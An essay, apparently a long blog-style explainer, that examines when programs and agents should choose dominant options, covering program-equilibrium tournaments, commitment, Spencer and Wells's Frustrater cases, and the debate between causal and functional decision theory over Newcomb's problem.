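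X's programmer can prevent all these failures by making X break ties in favour of a weakly dominant option and by building the default equilibrium from that option and Y's best response to it. This pair is always an equilibrium, because a weakly dominant option is a best response to every move, though not always the only one. With both changes, orthonormal's remark is true of weak dominance too.

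Deleting weakly dominated options from the table before looking for an equilibrium is a more obvious repair, but an unreliable one. As *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) points out, this can remove equilibria, which deleting strictly dominated options never does, and the result may depend on the order of deletion. In *Golden Balls*, if the programmer first deletes X's option to split, X can only steal, as intended. If the programmer first deletes Y's option to split, both of X's remaining options pay zero, so neither dominates the other and the procedure stops with "split" still available to X.

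### Payoffs that the program cannot read

The proof assumes that X has the correct payoff table. Orthonormal states this assumption explicitly, noting that X can read the payoffs from the game's code only if its inference module is powerful enough. Suppose the game pays 1 for option *a* and 10 for option *b*, but computes the 10 with a calculation too long for X's module to finish. Option *b* is strictly dominant, but X can't determine that, and its instructions don't cover a table with a missing payoff, so it might output either option.

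A program with false beliefs about its payoffs can fail to choose the dominant strategy. The naive program took $1 instead of $10 for this reason, and it might fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. A commenter on *Decision Theories* considered a version that pays $11 for defecting against a cooperator, $10 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. To cooperate with a defector, the naive program would have to prove that cooperating pays nothing, which is true, and that defecting pays a negative amount, which can be true only as a spurious counterfactual. The causal program avoids this mistake because it calculates its payoffs by substitution. Its choice of dominant strategies therefore depends as much on how it calculates payoffs as on how it chooses between actions.

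X could also read every payoff correctly but run out of time before finding an equilibrium. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that no known algorithm finds an equilibrium of every two-player game in polynomial time. A strictly dominant option is much easier to find, because X only has to identify the best option in each column and check that it is always the same one, with no ties. This doesn't require Y's payoffs, which X would need to compute an equilibrium. A programmer who wants X to find strictly dominant options reliably should therefore have it look for one first.

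### When only the opponent has a dominant option

X never plays a strictly dominated option, but it does not assume that Y will avoid one. That matters in the following game, where each cell lists X's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **b** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |

For Y, L strictly dominates R, since it pays 2 rather than 1 against *a* and 4 rather than 3 against *b*. X has no dominant option, because *a* is better against L and *b* is better against R. Game theorists would solve this game by repeated elimination of dominated moves:

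1. Delete R, because L pays Y more in both rows.
2. In the column that remains, *a* pays X 2 and *b* pays 0, so delete *b*.

This leaves *a* and L, which give each player a payoff of 2. According to a theorem in *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011), when repeated elimination of strictly dominated moves leaves only one pair, that pair is the game's only Nash equilibrium. X therefore plays *a* by default.

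The second deletion is justified only if X can rely on Y to avoid R. The causal program doesn't need to rely on this, because it can read Y's code. If Y's programmer has submitted a program that always plays R, X deduces this and plays *b*, the move that the second step deleted. Against R, *b* is the better reply, since it gives X 1 and *a* gives X nothing. But X ends up with 1 instead of 2, and Y with 3 instead of 2.

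A dominated move can do better when the other player's move depends on it. L is better than R for Y against any fixed move by X, but X chooses its move after reading Y's program. If the program always plays L, X plays *a* and Y gets 2. If it always plays R, X plays *b* and Y gets 3. Y's programmer is choosing between these two cells, which are in different rows, while L is dominant because of comparisons between cells in the same row.

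Like the earlier game with the program that always output *y*₂, this one contradicts orthonormal's general claim that the causal program is unexploitable. Orthonormal reasoned that if Y is trying to maximize its own payoff, X should end up with at least the value of its worst equilibrium. When X deduces Y's move, X plays a best response to it, so if Y's move were also a best response to X's, the pair would be an equilibrium and the conclusion would follow. But R is not Y's best response to *b*, since L would have given Y a payoff of 4. Y's programmer did the maximizing, by choosing a program that makes a poor reply to X's move in order to influence that move.

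In the market version of this tactic, which economists call Stackelberg competition, one firm fixes its output first. According to Conitzer, the player who commits must be unable to reverse the commitment, and the other player must see it before moving. The tournament meets both requirements, because X can read Y's code and Y cannot change it.

Y's programmer can do still better by committing to a mixture of moves. Suppose Y plays L 33% of the time and R 67% of the time, using its own source of random numbers. X can deduce the probabilities but not the outcome. Playing *a* is worth 0.33 × 2 = 0.66 to X and playing *b* is worth 0.67 × 1 = 0.67, so X plays *b*. Y then averages 0.33 × 4 + 0.67 × 3 = 3.33, and X averages 0.67.

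Y must make the random choice while it is running. If the programmer instead drew L or R with the same probabilities before submitting the program and wrote only the result into the code, X would read the result and respond to it. Y would average 0.33 × 2 + 0.67 × 3 = 2.67, less than the 3 it could get by always playing R. Conitzer makes this distinction between committing to a mixture and randomizing over what to commit to.

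The mixed commitment is also more fragile. Under it, X prefers *b* to *a* by only 0.01, so a slight change in the payoffs could make X switch. When R is certain, X prefers *b* by a full point. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) draws a similar contrast in a game with two options for each player. The best commitment in that game is either a single move, which is stable because the follower has only one best reply, or a mixture that leaves the follower indifferent, which may be unstable.

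Once X has deduced the mixture Y plays, X's average payoff is at least two-thirds. X could guarantee that average against any Y by playing *a* a third of the time and *b* the rest, and a best response to Y's mixture does at least as well. If X has deduced nothing, it plays *a* by default and gets 0 if Y plays R.

Y can gain a lot from commitment in other games too. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives a short proof of a result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. The result implies that a player who commits to the best possible mixed strategy against one opponent gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium, provided that the opponent breaks ties in that player's favour. So if X breaks ties in Y's favour, a programmer who knows that X will deduce Y's strategy and respond to it can always secure at least the payoff of Y's best equilibrium.

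This need not hurt X. In the stag hunt, a program that always hunts stag leads X to hunt stag too, and both get 4. Conitzer notes that in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the best mixed strategy to commit to is the same cautious strategy a player would use without commitment. Y gains nothing from being read in such a game, so orthonormal's claim holds there.

The variant with a threshold satisfies a version of the claim in every game, if outcomes are compared with its own default equilibrium. Either X does better than in that equilibrium or Y does no better. X plays its best response to a move it has deduced only when this gives it a higher payoff than the default equilibrium. When X plays its part in the default instead, Y cannot get more than its equilibrium payoff, because Y's part was already a best response to X's.

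### When the program has a dominant option

Orthonormal's claim about the ordinary causal program does hold whenever X has a strictly dominant option *d*. X plays *d* whatever it reads, so Y's programmer cannot influence X's move by making a commitment. In every equilibrium of the game, X plays *d* and Y plays a best response to *d*, so no opponent can earn more against X than Y does in equilibrium. In Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, no opponent of X can earn more than $1,000.

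This does not guarantee X a good result. An opponent that doesn't mind losing money might choose a move that leaves both sides with less than in equilibrium. X can also lose out by being so predictable. The standard example of the value of commitment, which appears in both Conitzer's article and Conitzer and Korzhyk's, is a game in which the row player has a strictly dominant option. Here X is the row player:

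| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

X gets one more from *Up* than from *Down* in each column, so X always plays *Up*. Y's best response is *Left*, and each gets 1. No opponent can exploit X here, because the most Y can get against *Up* is 1. But if X's programmer had submitted a program that always plays *Down*, an opponent that read it would have chosen *Right*, and the programmer would have got 2 while Y still got 1. A program that played *Up* 49% of the time and *Down* 51% of the time would have done even better. Y would still have preferred *Right*, by 0.51 to 0.49, and X's programmer would have averaged 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

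X cannot get a payoff of 2 by announcing that it will play *Down*. As Conitzer notes, a player who merely states this intention still has a reason to play *Up*, because *Up* gives a payoff one higher whatever the other player does. An opponent that can read the causal program's code will see that it always plays *Up*, and will choose *Left*.

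## When is it right to choose by dominance?

The causal program takes a strictly dominant option because it compares payoffs within one column of the table at a time. That comparison is a good guide to action only if the choice doesn't affect which column is the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. Both comparisons are correct, but he has overlooked that studying makes him more likely to pass.

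Spencer and Wells illustrate the same mistake in *Why Take Both Boxes?* with an example adapted from the philosopher James Joyce. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist demands $10. She has excellent reason to believe the extortionist's claim that her windshield will be intact when she returns if she pays, and smashed if she doesn't. A new windshield costs $1,000.

| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
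|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | −$1,000 |

Refusing is strictly dominant because it saves her $10 in each column. But paying puts her in the left-hand column and refusing puts her in the right-hand one, so she loses $10 if she pays and $1,000 if she refuses. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that she should pay.

### Causal dominance

Two-boxers therefore rely on a more careful principle, which allows only causally independent states as columns. These are facts about the world that the agent knows her act cannot influence. Suppose she lists such states, exactly one of which must hold. One option causally dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every state on the list. The principle of causal dominance forbids choosing a causally dominated option.

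The principle doesn't tell the moviegoer to refuse, because she can influence the state of her windshield. If she wants a table with causally independent columns, she can let them describe the extortionist's plans:

| | Smashes only if unpaid | Smashes either way | Never smashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −$10 | −$1,010 | −$10 |
| **Refuse** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

Neither option dominates now. Paying saves her $990 in the first column and costs her $10 in the other two, so if these are the only possibilities, she should pay whenever she gives the first one a probability above 1%. In 1981 David Lewis built a version of causal decision theory on columns of this sort, each of which describes whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does.

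In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent knows that she can't change that. Since the box's contents are causally independent of her choice, taking both boxes causally dominates taking one. Defecting causally dominates cooperating in the same way if the two prisoners have no contact. If the opponent has read the agent's source code, it is less clear that the opponent's move is causally independent of the agent's.

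Two-boxers value the argument from causal dominance because it doesn't rely on any formula for expected value. One-boxers reject the causal formula and two-boxers reject the evidential one, so neither side can persuade the other by calculating. To follow the dominance argument, the agent only has to consider the case where the opaque box is full and the case where it is empty, and notice that she would have more money in either case if she took both boxes.

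### Why causal decision theory entails the principle

A causal decision theorist must accept the principle, because it follows from how the theory values options. Robert Stalnaker proposed the usual formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print six years later. To value an act, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by her confidence that it would follow *if she performed the act*, and adds up the products.

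The formula becomes simpler when the states are causally independent. The agent then knows that a state S would hold if she performed the act exactly when S holds anyway. Her confidence that S would hold if she acted is therefore just her confidence in S, and it is the same for every act she considers. Write C(S) for this confidence, which philosophers call her credence, and V(A, S) for the value of doing A when S holds. The causal expected value of A is then

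C(S₁)V(A, S₁) + C(S₂)V(A, S₂) + …

Subtracting the value of another option, B, gives the lead of A over B:

C(S₁)[V(A, S₁) − V(B, S₁)] + C(S₂)[V(A, S₂) − V(B, S₂)] + …

This sum is the same as the one for the average lead of the causal program's dominant option, except that it uses an agent's credences instead of the probabilities the program deduces. If A causally dominates B, every bracketed term is positive, so A's average lead over B is positive and B cannot have the highest causal expected value.

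In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent weights the $1,000 difference in each case by its credence in that case. The two credences add up to 1, so the expected value of taking both boxes is exactly $1,000 higher, whatever the agent believes about the opaque box.

This calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy, so even a perfect predictor would not change the result. Some theorists think that taking one box is clearly right at least when the predictor is perfect, since the agent is then in effect choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Sobel disagreed because an agent who takes one box, though certain to find the million, would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

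Because the theory entails the principle, a single case in which a rational agent ought to choose a causally dominated option would refute both. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think they have found such cases.

### Predictors that try to frustrate

One of their cases challenges the theory but not the principle. An agent may take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. If it predicted that she would take one of the boxes, it put all the money in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

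| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box A** | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| **Box B** | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| **Envelope** | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty, so Spencer and Wells hold that the agent should take the envelope. A causal decision theorist must disagree, because the boxes hold $100 between them in every column and their causal expected values therefore add up to $100. At least one box must have an expected value of $50 or more, which is more than the envelope's $40.

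Cases like this can arise in everyday life. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can get home by ferry or by either of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which one is faster changes from day to day. If the commuter believes that other commuters think the same way, then choosing a highway is a sign that it will be the slow one.

Neither box causally dominates the envelope, since each is empty in one column. But a coin toss between the boxes averages $50 in every column, so it dominates the envelope, just as a mixture of *Up* and *Middle* dominates *Down* although neither does alone. Spencer and Wells therefore assume that the agent cannot randomize, or that the Frustrater detects and severely punishes people who do.

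That assumption doesn't hold in orthonormal's tournament, where each program has its own source of random numbers. Suppose the Frustrater were an opponent whose programmer earned money only for correct predictions. The game would then have one Nash equilibrium, in which the causal program takes A or B with equal probability. If the program could deduce nothing about its opponent, it would follow that strategy and average $50, more than the envelope pays.

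The order of decisions also matters. Suppose the agent must first decide whether to give up the envelope, and chooses between A and B only afterwards. She can foresee that giving it up would leave her with a box that is probably empty, so under causal decision theory she should now keep the envelope. Spencer and Wells accept this but point out that their problem is different, because in it she makes a single choice among three options.

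### Choosing a dominated option

They use the Semi-Frustrater case against causal dominance itself. The agent presses either a white button or a black one and receives the contents of the box of that color. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The Semi-Frustrater has tried to predict which button she will press and has put the money in the box of the other color. She may use either hand, and she gets an extra $5 for using her right. But the Semi-Frustrater has scanned only half of her brain, so it predicts right-handed presses with 90% reliability and left-handed presses with only 50%.

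| | White box holds $100 | Black box holds $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **White button, right hand** | $105 | $5 |
| **White button, left hand** | $100 | $0 |
| **Black button, right hand** | $5 | $105 |
| **Black button, left hand** | $0 | $100 |

The agent can't influence where the money is. For each button, then, using the right hand causally dominates using the left, by $5. But the average winnings are very different:

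- Right hand: 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15
- Left hand: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent must use her left hand but may press either button. If they are right, rationality requires her to choose a causally dominated option. They recognize that this conflicts with a widely accepted rule. Game theory textbooks routinely forbid strictly dominated strategies, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has called a version of the rule "an uncontroversial principle of decision theory".

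One objection is that one-boxers argue the same way about Newcomb's problem. They too recommend a causally dominated option because the people who choose it end up richer, and two-boxers reject that argument. Spencer and Wells answer that an agent who tries to follow causal decision theory is in a different position in the two cases. In Newcomb's problem, she can decide to take both boxes, become sure that she will, infer that the opaque box is probably empty, and still see that taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

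A causal decision theorist facing the Semi-Frustrater cannot settle on a choice. If she becomes sure that she will press white with her right hand, she should be 90% confident that the money is in the black box. By the causal calculation, pressing white is then worth $15, and pressing black with the same hand is worth 0.9 × $105 + 0.1 × $5 = $95. If she switches to black, the same calculation favors white. Whatever she expects to do, she expects another option to be better. Right-handers also win less than left-handers, and worse opportunities can't explain the difference, because every agent in this case chooses in a room that holds exactly $105.

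The judgment that the agent should use her left hand is plausible, but like the earlier case it depends on her being unable to randomize. If she could choose the button by tossing a coin and press it with her right hand, without the Semi-Frustrater foreseeing the result or punishing her, she would get $5 plus an even chance of $100. That averages $55, which is more than she can expect from using her left hand, and she wouldn't have to choose a dominated option.

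### Ruling options out and picking one

Under the principle of causal dominance, an agent should rule out every causally dominated option. This entails the weaker principle that if one option causally dominates *all* the others, she should choose it, since ruling out the others leaves only that one.

The Semi-Frustrater is not a counterexample to the weaker principle, because none of its four options dominates all the others. Pressing white with the right hand is better than pressing white with the left whichever box holds the money, but it is worse than pressing black with either hand if the money is in the black box.

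Spencer and Wells argue that no such case could threaten the dominance principle if the agent is ideal, meaning that she knows her own beliefs and desires and is logically omniscient, so no calculation is too long for her. Suppose that one option causally dominates all the others. Exactly one of the causally independent states is real. The agent may not know which, but she knows that the dominant option does best in it, because that option does best in every state. Becoming sure that she will choose this option may change her opinion about which state is real, as it does when a two-boxer infers that the box is empty. But the payoffs in each state stay the same, so she still knows that her option is best and, unlike in the button case, has no reason to switch.

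Orthonormal's remark about the causal program relies only on the weaker principle, since a strictly dominant strategy beats every alternative. Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma each have only two options, so an option that dominates the other dominates every alternative. Even if Spencer and Wells are right about the Semi-Frustrater, then, their case is no reason to take one box or to cooperate. It does bear on the causal program's avoidance of strictly dominated options even in games where no option is dominant.

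### Payoffs that the agent has not worked out

The weaker principle can fail for agents who are not ideal. Spencer and Wells describe a firefighter on her way to a burning building with three doors. She calculates the causal expected value of entering by each door and writes the results on a card. When she arrives, the card is gone, and the residents will die if she stops to recalculate. She remembers that the middle door is worth 9 and that one of the outer doors is worth 10 and the other 0, but not which. Spencer and Wells hold that she should use the middle door, although the door on the right is in fact worth 10. If she has no idea which outer door is better, each is worth 5 to her on average.

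In a variant called the Dominating Fire, the right-hand door also causally dominates the other two, and the firefighter doesn't know it. She may have a table of all the payoffs in her memory but no time to survey it. Spencer and Wells think she should still use the middle door, because a fact she is in no position to know doesn't affect what it is rational for her to do.

The causal program can face the same difficulty. In the game that pays 1 for *a* and 10 for *b*, but computes the 10 through a calculation that X cannot finish, *b* is strictly dominant but X cannot establish this. By the standard that Spencer and Wells apply to the firefighter, outputting *a* would not be an irrational choice for X.

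Unlike orthonormal's program, the firefighter has a way to choose. She can average over the values that each door might have, and so compare doors she has not finished evaluating. Spencer and Wells treat this average as a separate quantity, an expectation of an expectation, and allow for further layers when an agent is unsure of that too. A programmer could give X a similar step. If X assigned the missing payoff an even chance of being 0 or 10, it would value *b* at 5 and choose it over *a*. With an even chance of 0 or 1, it would value *b* at 0.5 and choose *a*. X would then have an answer in every game, but it might not find the dominant option.

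### Another argument for two boxes

If the principle of causal dominance is false, the standard argument for taking both boxes loses its main premise. Spencer and Wells offer a replacement based on a distinction between two senses of "ought". An agent *objectively* ought to choose the option with the highest actual value, which is the value of the outcome it would in fact produce. What she *rationally* ought to do must be something that can guide her, given what she is in a position to know.

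Suppose an agent must take one of three opaque boxes. She knows that the middle one contains $9, and one of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other nothing. Objectively she ought to take the box with $10, but rationally she ought to take the $9, because she can't tell which outer box contains the $10.

Sometimes an agent can know which option has the highest actual value without knowing what that value is. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't know whether the two boxes contain $1,000 or $1,001,000 in total, but she knows that taking both would get her $1,000 more than taking one. Spencer and Wells argue from this as follows:

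1. If an agent is in a position to know that one option has the highest actual value, and would still be in a position to know it on the supposition that she chooses that option, then she is rationally required to choose it.
2. An agent in Newcomb's problem is in this position with respect to taking both boxes.
3. So she is rationally required to take both boxes.

The clause about supposing that she chooses the option is there to deal with predictors. Imagine a row of four boxes. The two in the middle are transparent and hold $9 each. The two at the ends are opaque, and one holds $10 while the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 at the right end if it expected her to choose from the left half of the row, and at the left end if it expected her to choose from the right half. If she expects to take the $9 on the left, she may well know that the $10 is at the far right. But if we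 suppose that she chooses the box at the far right, the predictor probably foresaw this and put the $10 at the left end. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should take one of the $9 boxes, even though she knows, for the moment, which box holds more.

Other causal decision theorists had tried to deal with unstable choices by preferring options that are *ratifiable*. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Spencer and Wells object that ratifiability does not make an option worth more, and they support this with a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells:

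| | Predicted J | Predicted K | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shell J** | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| **Shell K** | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| **Shell L** | $0 | $10 | $9 |

J is the only ratifiable choice, so an agent who always prefers ratifiable options must take it, even if she is confident that the predictor expected K or L and that J is therefore empty. The causal program's default could lead to a similar result. Suppose the predictor were an opponent that earned money only for correct predictions. In one equilibrium, X would take J, the opponent would predict it, and X would get $1. In another, each side would pick K or L at random, and X would average $9.50. A program with the first equilibrium as its default would take J whenever it could deduce nothing about the opponent.

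The actual value of an option is what the agent would expect from it if she knew every fact that her act cannot influence. A one-boxer who wants to resist the argument for two boxes has to deny that actual value determines what an agent objectively ought to do. Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, suggested an alternative to Spencer and Wells. His measure is what the agent would expect from the option if she knew only the facts about which her act gives no evidence. Her act does give evidence about the contents of the opaque box, so this measure excludes them, and taking one box has the higher value.

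Spencer and Wells reply with the Frustrater. If box A contains the $100, then by Ahmed's standard the agent objectively ought to take the envelope with $40, which is hard to believe. They admit that the standard is coherent, though, and a one-boxer might accept this consequence. Their argument will probably persuade mainly people who already judge an act by what it would bring about. It is more useful for explaining why dominance can be reliable in Newcomb's problem even if it fails against the Semi-Frustrater.

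### How causal decision theorists can reply

A published reply to the Frustrater questions whether the agent should have any precise credences about the boxes. It relies on the idea of unspecific evidence, which does not justify any exact probability. In Adam Elga's example, a stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No particular number seems to be the right probability that the next item will be toothpaste.

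Evidence can also be specific about one question but not about a closely related one. Scott Sturgeon imagines a box of colored balls. Exactly three are blue, and exactly one of those three has a red spot. If someone draws a ball, the probability that it has a red spot *given that it is blue* is one third, but the unconditional probability that it has a red spot could be almost anything.

Newcomb's problem may have the same structure. A record of 10,000 earlier predictions would justify one precise credence that the opaque box is full given that the agent takes one box, and another given that she takes both. But she could not work out from the record how confident to be that the box is full before she knows her choice. Without that credence she cannot calculate causal expected values, but she can still choose, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever her credence is.

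Neither of the Frustrater's boxes is better than the envelope on every credence. If the agent should have no precise credences, causal decision theory gives her no recommendation, so it does not imply that taking the envelope is irrational.

Dominance requires a single alternative that is better in every case. On every credence, one of the boxes is better than the envelope, but it may not be the same box each time, so dominance does not rule out the envelope. Similarly, with the three boxes, one of the outer boxes always holds more than the $9 in the middle, yet taking the $9 is sensible.

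This defence of the envelope is sound as long as the agent cannot randomize. A coin toss between the outer boxes averages only $5, less than the $9 in the middle box. But a coin toss between the Frustrater's boxes averages $50 whatever the agent's credences, so if it were available, it would be a single alternative that always beats the envelope.

The reply leaves causal decision theory with no recommendation, even though the right choice seems clear. Defenders of the theory can add a rule for agents without precise credences, but choosing one is hard. Isaac Levi's rule permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one of the credences that the evidence leaves open. This excludes the envelope, which doesn't have the highest expected value on any of them. A more cautious rule selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. It can favor the envelope, which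 is worth $40 on every credence, while each box may be worth nothing on some. But this rule seems to lead agents to refuse new information in some situations.

Appealing to unspecific evidence is a much weaker reply to the Semi-Frustrater. Using the right hand pays $5 more than using the left whichever box holds the money, so the left hand is dominated whatever the agent's credences are. The cautious rule also favors the right hand, because if the evidence leaves all credences open, the lowest expected value is $5 for a right-handed press and $0 for a left-handed one.

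Anyone who wants to keep the principle of causal dominance must therefore insist that using the left hand is irrational, even though left-handers average $35 more. In favor of this view, a left-hander who finds $100 could have had $105 by pressing the same button with the other hand, and one who finds nothing could have had $5. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Andrew Bacon showed in 2022 that only an agent who follows causal decision theory maximizes the expectation of actual value, which he takes to be the basic guide to action. Spencer and Wells deny that any one quantity can guide an agent in every decision.

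Both sides of the argument over the Semi-Frustrater agree that using the right hand adds $5 to whatever the box contains, and that people who use their left hand can expect to leave with more money. The argument is hard to resolve because they disagree about which of these facts should decide the choice, and no further detail about the boxes would settle that.

### What philosophers choose

Causal decision theorists and Spencer and Wells at least agree that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but many people disagree. In 1974, after Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their answers, and 483 of them (74%) would have taken one box. Readers who cared enough to write may not have been typical.

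Philosophers lean slightly the other way. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% favored two boxes, 31.2% favored one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. The figures total 101% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. They cover only 1,071 people, since the other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Bourget and Chalmers asked about the boxes, not dominance, so the two-boxers may include people who, like Spencer and Wells, reject the principle of causal dominance.

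Decision theorists favor two boxes much more strongly. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 who answered chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

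## Does the opponent's move depend on mine if it has read my code?

Whether the causal dominance argument applies in the tournament depends on how the opponent's move is related to the agent's. If neither X nor Y uses random numbers, X's code determines X's output. Y computes its move from X's code, so that code also helps determine Y's output, and once the programmers have submitted their programs, only one pair of moves is logically possible. The causal program nevertheless deduces that Y outputs *y* and then compares U(x₁, *y*) with U(x₂, *y*), although at most one of those pairs can occur. When it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it compares mutual defection with cooperating against a defector, even though a deterministic program cannot cooperate while its copy, in the same position, defects.

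A commenter on the third post of orthonormal's series asked how it could be sensible to treat a program's output as separate from everything else when the opponent has the program's source code. Orthonormal replied that causal decision theory does this, whether or not it is sensible. The theory avoids harmful self-reference by varying the agent's decision while holding everything else fixed, including any copies of the agent's code. It therefore counts a decision's effect on agents who see its consequences, but not on agents who predict it.

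The commenter answered that the real decision is what code to write, and that changing the code can change both outputs. The two were discussing different decisions. A programmer chooses the code before Y reads it, and X chooses a move afterwards. Nobody in this dispute denies that the programmer's choice can affect Y. They disagree about whether X should evaluate its options as the programmer would.

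### The causalist's answer

For a causal decision theorist, Y's move does not depend on X's, because Y already has a copy of X's code by the time X compares payoffs, and X cannot change that copy. The moves may be correlated because X's code is a common cause of both, but that does not mean one move influences the other.

The smoking lesion problem is the standard illustration. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smoked and no one else did, the evidential calculation would give the same totals as in Newcomb's problem: $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. But abstaining can't remove a lesion, so causal decision theory recommends smoking.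 Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike. On this view, someone who takes one box makes the same mistake as someone who gives up smoking to avoid the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the box problem and the smoking problem are alike. They imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments. One is to take a single box, and it takes effect before the prediction. The other is never to smoke, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will accept the first because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. So the problems differ even by the standards of causal decision theory, which shows that the predictor responds to what sort of agent she is. A causalist can accept this and still insist that an agent who is already facing the boxes, and has made no commitment, can influence only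 whether she gets the extra $1,000.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, from 2010, and the later functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other systems may also evaluate. Under both theories, the agent should ask which output of that function would have the best results.

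Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that systems computing the same function are *subjunctively dependent* on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, a different result would have led to a different note. Mere correlation does not qualify. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

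A good predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so its forecast depends on the function's output. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It also recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because a lesion has no such model.

An opponent can read X's code without its move depending on what X outputs. Suppose Y cooperates with every program whose code has an even number of characters. Y's move depends on X's code but not on that code's output, so a functional agent would defect against Y, as a causal one would. If Y instead works out what X will output and makes the same move, it is evaluating X's function, and a functional agent would cooperate.

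The twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the calculations differ. A causal agent treats her twin's choice as fixed, so with Lewis's payoffs both twins defect and get $1,000 each. A functional agent considers what would happen if the reasoning they share reached each conclusion:

- Cooperate: both cooperate, and she gets $1,000,000
- Defect: both defect, and she gets $1,000

She cooperates, and so does her twin.

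Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating here, but it disagrees with functional decision theory when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a homeowner who has heard a rumor of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying proves that she has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying does not get rid of termites. If their probability is *p*, a homeowner disposed to pay loses $1,000,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*) on average, and one disposed to refuse loses $1,000,000*p*. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing.

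Causal and functional decision theorists also disagree about which option is dominant against a twin. In Lewis's table, defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. A functional agent considers only the two cells in which the twins choose alike, where cooperating pays $999,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each way of imagining alternative acts has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between decision theories. They compare the causal method to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

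An appeal to dominance already assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Everyone rejects the dominance argument for refusing to pay the extortionist in the parking lot, because paying affects whether the windshield gets broken. The open question is whether a dominance argument requires the columns of the payoff table to be only causally independent of the choice, or logically independent as well.

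### Acts and rules

A causal decision theorist can take one box without talking about mathematical functions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how. An ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff, with arrows from the first two to the payoff. The paper gives each node a parent that represents the mechanism behind it. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which has an arrow to the decision and, because a good predictor responds to the rule, another to the predictor's mechanism.

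A causal agent can intervene on either her decision or the rule that produces it, setting its value and recalculating everything downstream. In both cases, every arrow in the graph represents ordinary physical causation. If she intervenes on the decision, she cuts it off from the rule, so the prediction doesn't change and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. If she intervenes on the rule, the change affects both the prediction and the decision, and taking one box is worth more.

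MacDermott and colleagues call the version that intervenes on the rule *updateless*, because it evaluates rules without taking into account what the agent has since observed. This matters when both boxes are transparent and the predictor has supplied the million only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it. An ordinary causal or evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the two rules compare as follows:

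- Leave the $1,000 only if the million is there: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Always take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

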